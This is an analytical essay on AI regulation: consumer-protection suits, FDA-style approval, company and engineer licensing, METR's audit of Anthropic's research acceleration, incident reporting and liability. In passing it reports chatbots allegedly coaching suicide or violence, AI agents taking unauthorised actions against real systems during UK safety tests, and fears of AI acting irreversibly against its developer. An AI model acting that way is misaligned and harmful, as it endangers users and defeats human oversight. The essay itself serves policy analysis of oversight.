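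Bans on unauthorised practice exist to protect clients, but the plaintiff here, Nippon, is the client's opponent. Escher and colleagues also cite research showing that lawyers complain about unlicensed practice more often than consumers do. An older case suggests even a win for Nippon might change little. In 1999 a federal court in Texas found that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for writing wills and similar documents, was practising law. The state legislature responded by exempting software that carries a disclaimer.

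State attorneys general have used broader laws. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people towards suicide or violence. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect, but that it has age-specific protections many rivals lack, including parental controls and break reminders. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wants rules for the whole industry, not just one company. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September.

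| Legal response | Likely change to the product | What could stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| AB 489 | No medical titles or credentials, and perhaps a less doctor-like tone | The medical advice |
| Illinois therapy law | A licensed therapist in charge, or no AI therapy in the state | General chats about feelings |
| A win for Nippon | Explanations of the law, but no advice on a user's own case | Errors in the explanations |
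| Consumer protection suits | Stronger safeguards, or more modest claims about safety | Whatever a court or settlement doesn't cover |

The consumer protection suits may have the widest effect, because they can cover any harmful answer that contradicts what the company told its customers. They can also change products without a new AI law. Levy reports that Meta agreed in August to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state.

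### Where would people go instead?

A ban on chatbot advice helps only people who then find something better. In a hypothetical example, tenants facing eviction make the right decision 90% of the time with a lawyer, 70% with a chatbot and 55% alone. If a share *q* of chatbot users would hire a lawyer after a ban and the rest would decide alone, the gains and losses are equal when 20 × *q* = 15 × (1 − *q*), so *q* is about 0.43. Below that share, the ban does more harm than good. Most people who ask a chatbot about an eviction probably can't afford a lawyer, so a complete ban is hard to defend in this example. But if tenants made the right decision only 50% of the time with the chatbot, they would do better without it.

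Strict rules could also push people towards tools with less supervision. The therapy app Ash blocked users in Illinois after the state's law passed, and its maker complained that ordinary chatbots remained available. People can also download many models, including 17 of the 23 that Escher and colleagues tested, and run them without the developer's filters. A court order against OpenAI wouldn't change how models already downloaded behave. Some users plausibly switch, but there seems to be no study of how many. Researchers could compare the use of therapy apps, general chatbots and crisis lines in Illinois and similar states before and after the law.

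Lax rules cause harms that are just as hard to count. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope in study* reports a survey in which 14% of users, or about 14 million people, said they had skipped a visit to a provider because of something AI told them. Some had a cold and avoided a trip, but others may have missed something serious. In Sichuan, patients with the chatbot were no more likely to miss their appointments, but they had already decided to see a doctor.

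If the man with asthma stays at home and gets worse, the chatbot company has a record of the conversation but doesn't learn what happened to him, and the hospital that treats him may never learn that he used a chatbot. Chen and colleagues could measure the effects of chatbot advice because they had linked the chat logs to the hospital's records.

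## Which of these rules could work for general-purpose models?

Regulators of general-purpose models almost never have linked records like those from the Sichuan hospital. Rules in health care, law and education worked better where such information existed and somebody had a reason to act on it. Five conditions seem to have helped:

1. The tool had a defined use, so a regulator or buyer could write a test for it.
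2. Somebody could recognise a failure when they saw one.
3. Somebody had a motive to look for failures.
4. Somebody knew how often people used the tool, which turns a count of failures into a rate.
5. Whoever was at fault could afford to pay for the harm.

Few rules met all five conditions. Courts, for example, catch invented citations but don't know how many briefs lawyers write with AI, so they can't tell whether the error rate is rising. The list of conditions comes from fairly few cases and may be incomplete.

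| Condition | Example from the sectors | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Defined use | Eye-screening software for one disease and one camera | Almost any question |
| Recognisable failure | A citation to a case that doesn't exist | Easy for a fake citation, hard for bad advice about chest pain |
| Checker with a motive | The opposing lawyer | Usually just the user, who asked because they didn't know the answer |
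| Known number of uses | Medical procedures in insurance claims | The developer can count conversations, but outsiders can't |
| Party able to pay | A hospital and its insurer | A large developer for ordinary harm, nobody for a catastrophe |

### Everyday errors and catastrophes

Hospitals, courts and schools already deal with everyday errors such as wrong doses, invented rulings and unfair marks, which happen often enough to study. Evidence from these sectors applies directly to such errors, whether they come from a specialist tool or a chatbot.

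The worst fears about general-purpose models are that one might help somebody build a biological weapon, or act against its developer's wishes in a way that nobody can reverse. No such catastrophe has happened, so researchers can't compare how often they happen before and after a rule takes effect.

A clean record is also weak evidence of safety. Suppose five developers each work for four years, or 20 developer-years in total, without causing a catastrophe. If each has the same independent chance *p* of causing one in any year, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)²⁰. That falls below 5% only when *p* is above about 14%, so four years without a catastrophe would be compatible with an annual risk that hardly anyone would accept.

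Evidence from health care, law and education mostly helps indirectly with catastrophic risks. It shows how companies, auditors and regulators behave when they check something, but it can't show that a particular rule would prevent a catastrophe.

### An FDA for AI models?

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) presents the case for checking AI before sale. A company can budget for a fine, but it earns nothing from a product it isn't allowed to sell. The institute argues that waiting until something goes wrong also leaves the hardest work to underfunded agencies, and that help tends to go to victims who can attract public attention. Premarket review instead puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer.

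Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, explain how this changes behaviour in the drug industry. Firms test more than they would by choice, because the regulator usually wants stronger evidence than they do. A firm with other drugs in development also has a reason to behave well, since it will need the same regulator's approval again. That incentive should be strong in AI, where the big developers keep releasing new models. There are also few big developers, which may make approval easier to run.

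Other features of drug approval have no good equivalent. The left column of the table lists some that Carpenter and Ezell identify, and the right column describes frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models.

| What drug approval relies on | Frontier AI |
|---|---|
| One identifiable product, the molecule | A model that its developer updates and other firms build into their own products |
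| A manageable list of harms, such as liver damage | No agreed list, and no sound way to put probabilities on the worst harms |
| Trials that outsiders can observe | Tests inside the company |
| Development that is hard to hide | Models that staff can use before the public hears of them |

Testing for everyday errors is feasible. If a model makes no dangerous mistakes on 300 independent questions about one topic, its rate of such mistakes on that topic is probably below 1%, because a model with a 1% rate would do this well only about 5% of the time. Covering 1,000 topics would take 300,000 graded answers, which is a large but not unreasonable number. But a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 10,000 dangerous mistakes per million questions, and users also ask about topics the tests don't cover.

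Approval therefore looks more workable for a service than for a model. A company that sells a health chatbot has chosen a use, so the FDA could compare the chatbot's answers with those of clinicians, an approach the agency is considering for generative AI devices. Approval of the underlying model would have to cover everything else the model can do.

The United States has already experienced approval without clear criteria. In July 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that a White House executive order on frontier AI had created an "FDA for AI" in practice. Anthropic's Claude Fable had been unavailable for weeks before it returned with new limits, and OpenAI had delayed a model, reportedly at the White House's request. Outsiders did not know what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. This is a serious objection to secret standards, but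 publishing the standards would answer much of it.

Published standards depend on a science of testing. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that favours seriously considering approval for frontier models, lists several steps that governments should take first. Cost also matters, since in Rogers's study expensive approval kept small firms out of the device market.

### Rules for the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating the company that makes the product, which avoids the problem of defining the product itself. They note that a pill generally can't become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. In their view, AI services are more like banking, because developers keep changing them and attackers keep finding new ways to misuse them.

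Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Lawmakers can track a company's spending more easily than how it trains a model. The rules could also address dangers that testing a model wouldn't reveal, such as a spy stealing research secrets or an employee sabotaging a safety system.

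Most existing proposals instead depend on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. A California bill vetoed in September 2024 set the line at 10²⁶ calculations. That month, OpenAI released an early version of o1 and a much smaller model, o1-mini, which performed well partly because they took longer over each answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below the line, although it beat many frontier models at coding and maths. Compute is also hard to measure. A developer may restart a failed training run or use one model to write training data for another, and lawmakers would have to decide whether to include those calculations.

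A threshold based on dangerous abilities could be worse, because a developer might avoid looking for them, just as a device maker can avoid a recall by never looking for faults.

Compute thresholds also cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price halved every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $12.5 million in six years. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, raised this objection in October 2026 to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft set the threshold at 10²⁵ calculations, and Sacks expected it to cover start-ups eventually. California's current law partly avoids this problem because it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations but applies its heaviest duties only to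 developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue.

A spending threshold has the opposite weakness, because a small company can do something dangerous without spending much. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) points out that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and alter. If abilities that cost $1 billion to develop this year cost $50 million in a few years, companies that the rules don't cover will have them too.

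Company rules would also miss many everyday errors. A start-up that sells tenants a legal chatbot built on somebody else's model would be far below the threshold, even though it chose how the model would be used and could test it for that use. Ball and Ramakrishnan aim their proposal at frontier risks and don't claim that it covers everything. But they are wary of rules based on use, and point to a 2025 Texas bill that might have required a small business to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media. That example is a good argument against vague drafting. Device law also depends on use, but it names the purposes that bring a product under review.

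### Licences for AI engineers

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Chinmayi Sharma (2025) proposes licensing the people who build AI. Engineers would need standard training and proof of competence before working on commercial products. They would have to follow technical and ethical standards and could lose their livelihood for poor work. The profession would largely police itself, as lawyers do.

Sharma opens with the rush to build AI tools for COVID-19. Developers produced hundreds within months, some in as little as four weeks. Studies later found basic errors in how developers had trained and tested the tools, and concluded that none was ready for patients, although hospitals were already using some.

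Licensing might well have helped there, because each tool had a stated use and another engineer could recognise the errors. Sharma also argues that engineers sometimes build bad systems because their employers tell them to. An engineer who could lose a licence would have a good reason to refuse, and the employer would find it harder to hire another licensed engineer to do the work.

The proposal suits general-purpose models less well. A lawyer signs a brief, so a court knows whom to punish. Hundreds of people may work on a model, and a wrong answer about a drug could come from the training data, a later adjustment or the way another company set up the product. Engineers also haven't yet agreed on what competent work looks like for many of these choices, so a disciplinary board would have few standards to apply.

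A narrower version might work better. American law already makes chief executives and chief financial officers certify their company's accounts. A state could similarly require a named, licensed engineer to sign a developer's risk report, which would give one person something to lose if the report were misleading. The engineer still wouldn't see most everyday errors.

Regulators could also give the AI something like a licence. Utah's pilots, in which doctors review less as the AI's record improves, come close to this, but each covers one narrow task. A chatbot's good record on acne would be little evidence that it gives good advice on evictions.

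### What an outside evaluator found at Anthropic

Illinois will be the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. Its law, signed in July 2026, requires the audits every year from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Such duties are rare elsewhere too. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined places that regulate AI but have no frontier developer of their own, and found that only the European Union legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

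Voluntary audits should start sooner. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, and Reuters reported in December that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so companies may hire some auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

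New York City's hiring audits achieved little because employers had so much freedom to decide whether to publish them and how to respond to bad results. Audits of frontier models could have the same problem. The work of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gives some idea of what better audits might reveal.

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models. One threshold in its safety policy is reached if AI's help with AI research doubles the pace at which AI improves. Progress that fast could leave people too little time to understand each new model. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on this risk didn't adequately support its conclusion. One problem was that the report relied on a survey about model use that provided little evidence about the overall risk.

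The August report said that AI was making Anthropic's research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in a private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from one indicator in the private version that the pace had risen by a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate if the estimate was right, but it hid how close the company was to its own threshold.

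METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

METR could go further because its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its AI for the work.

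METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When it included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. On a simple reading, AI alone would then have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7 (80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72). Whether a company has crossed a threshold of two can therefore depend on the test scores and on how much of the gain it credits to AI. Epic's sepsis model also looked better or worse depending on the definition used.

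Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and describe where important evidence was missing. That is more than the public gets from bank examiners, but readers have to trust METR's judgment of data they can't see.

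METR has also worked on weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have blocked the review's publication. Anthropic removed nothing, but an evaluator may soften its criticism if it knows the client can veto the report.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on current ones. An earlier version of the filing had warned that Anthropic might soon reach the threshold. METR's findings may have influenced the decision, but the timing alone doesn't show that they did.

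Audits suit catastrophic risks better than most other instruments because an auditor can compare a company's claims with its records before anything goes wrong. METR could make that comparison because Anthropic had set a threshold in advance and gave METR access. A law could require companies to set thresholds and give auditors access, so that a company with more to hide couldn't refuse.

### Fifteen days or 72 hours

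Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Medical device manufacturers normally have 30 days.

A short deadline is most useful when someone outside the company can still limit the damage. If thieves copied a model that can find flaws in software, a report within three days might let hospitals and power companies strengthen their defences, while a report after 15 days could come too late. An early report will often be wrong about the cause, though, so the state also needs a fuller account later. California has a separate 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

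The deadline hardly matters for everyday errors, because developers rarely learn that a wrong answer hurt someone. Even if they did, one patient's case wouldn't come close to meeting the legal definition of a critical safety incident.

Schwab and colleagues describe earlier research that found three gaps in California's system. It has no way to combine related incidents that are too small to report individually, developers don't have to report near misses, and nobody can escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible. Suppose a chatbot gives the same bad advice about two common drugs to 10,000 people, and 60 of them end up in different hospitals. California's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident. The state could easily treat these as 60 separate cases, none of them reportable.

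Near misses matter most for catastrophes, because they may be the only data available beforehand. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published an account of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded 19 such events in ten test runs. These tests try to provoke bad behaviour, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower, but at least the institute published the number of runs.

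Public counts of AI incidents don't account for how much AI is used. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. If AI use doubled over the same year, incidents per use would have fallen by about 22%.

Driverless cars show how a good denominator, in this case miles driven, makes it possible to compare safety records. Waymo, the largest American operator, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), though the analysis is the company's own. Driverless cars meet all five conditions fairly well. A car has a narrow job, crashes are easy to notice, and police, insurers and injured people all have reasons to record them. The company knows how far its cars have driven and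 can pay for the damage.

Even that record provides little evidence about deaths. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so human drivers would cause only about three deaths over 270 million average miles. With so few expected deaths, chance could easily make Waymo look much safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

An average can also hide an unusual danger. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody had crashed, but the state acted on the near miss without waiting for an injury.

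Chatbot developers could provide something similar for everyday errors. Suppose a developer published how many health conversations its chatbot had each month and let independent doctors grade a random 10,000 of them. If the doctors found 50 dangerous answers, the true rate would probably be between 0.4% and 0.7%. Someone would have to protect users' privacy, and the doctors still wouldn't know who had followed the advice. But people could compare the rate over time and between products, which they can't do with complaints alone.

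### Harm that nobody can pay for

Liability should be attractive for general-purpose models because it doesn't require a regulator to foresee every use. It works poorly when many people each lose a little. If bad tax advice from a chatbot cost a million people $20 each, the losses would total $20 million, but nobody would hire a lawyer to recover $20. A group lawsuit is possible when everyone received the same wrong answer, but much harder when each conversation was different. State attorneys general can act for people who wouldn't sue by themselves, as eight of them have against OpenAI.

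A very large harm creates a different problem because a developer can lose only what it has. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, so society would gain from any precaution that removed the risk for less than that. The developer's own expected loss is only $50 million a year, and a purely financial calculation would justify spending no more than that on prevention. Like the small hospital-bed maker, the developer is judgment-proof, even though it is one of the world's most valuable companies.

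Insurance is only a partial solution. American nuclear operators must buy private insurance and promise to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Together, these provide roughly $16 billion. The law caps the operators' liability, so the public would probably bear much of the cost if damage exceeded that amount. Insurers can inspect reactors and learn from decades of operation, but they would have much less evidence for pricing coverage of an AI catastrophe.

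Courts could make a developer pay more than the actual damage after an accident that might easily have been far worse. The developer would pay while it still had money, and other companies would have a reason to prevent similar accidents. But judges would have to estimate the size of a disaster that never happened.

People also disagree about whether following safety rules should protect a developer from lawsuits. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that compliance alone shouldn't protect companies, and that liability alone isn't enough to ensure safety. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

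A company might accept demanding inspections in return for legal protection that made clear what it could be sued over. Doctors also put clear liability rules first when asked what would increase their trust in AI. But full protection from lawsuits would remove the incentive to do more than the rules require, which is a bad bargain when regulators don't yet know what to require. Rogers's findings also suggest that some device makers became more careful after they lost a legal defence, though those results are disputed.

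A more limited approach would let a developer use compliance as evidence that it took reasonable care, but compliance alone wouldn't end the case. The evidence would be strong if inspectors had specifically examined and approved a safeguard, and very weak if the harm came from something they had never looked at.

### The dispute over Amodei's proposals

The passage on liability comes from an essay of 30 November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a federal law for frontier AI with five main parts:

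- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they had licensed, would examine the models.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
- A much more capable model couldn't help to improve later models until perhaps 60 to 90 days had passed.
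- The government could block a release, or the training or internal use of a model, if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

On the same day, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people and for companies to prove their safeguards before each step. VandeHei and Allen reported that Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. Sacks argued that a big lab with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs, while the many firms that make small custom models can't.

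The concern about fixed costs is reasonable. If assessments and audits cost $5 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and half of revenue for one that takes in $10 million. If the rules applied only to companies with revenue above $500 million, as in New York, the share would never exceed 1%. Sacks said in October that some ideas in the earlier draft bill could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, so part of the disagreement is about where to set the cut-off.

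A high cut-off wouldn't rule out capture altogether. Large companies could still shape the tests to suit their own products, and the people qualified to write them often work for those companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out after Amodei's first essay on the subject, in September, that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. Karpf's objection to letting the industry police itself is a good reason for a public agency to choose the auditors and write the tests, but a weaker reason to have no tests.

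Some politicians think companies should slow down voluntarily. Saunders (2026) reports in *AIPolitics 29* that in September, Sacks told the labs they didn't need anyone's permission, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said safety was the companies' responsibility. But a company that waits alone may lose customers to those that don't. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by six weeks and promised to try a 14-day waiting period. Both are much less than Amodei wants the law to require of every company.

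Others consider even the full plan too weak. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate the delays. Lifland's group wants a pause in AI research and an international agreement because it thinks making very advanced AI safe will take many years.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research |
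|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days |

These are middle estimates from very wide ranges, and nobody can test the model against past cases. But they suggest that when a company stops one activity and continues its other research, the delay can be much shorter than it sounds.

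A waiting period would be easier to enforce than most rules for catastrophic risks. An evaluator inside the company could check which models researchers had used and when, without waiting for harm or estimating its probability. Someone would still have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable than the last, and METR's results show how much that judgment can depend on the choice of benchmark.

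Officials would face harder decisions if they had the power to block a model. Lifland supports giving them that power but expects disputes, because the science of assessing these risks is immature. When FDA reviewers questioned Bayesian Health about its sepsis tool, they could draw on years of medical research into what sepsis is and how often doctors miss it. Officials deciding whether a new AI model poses an unacceptable risk have no comparable research to draw on.
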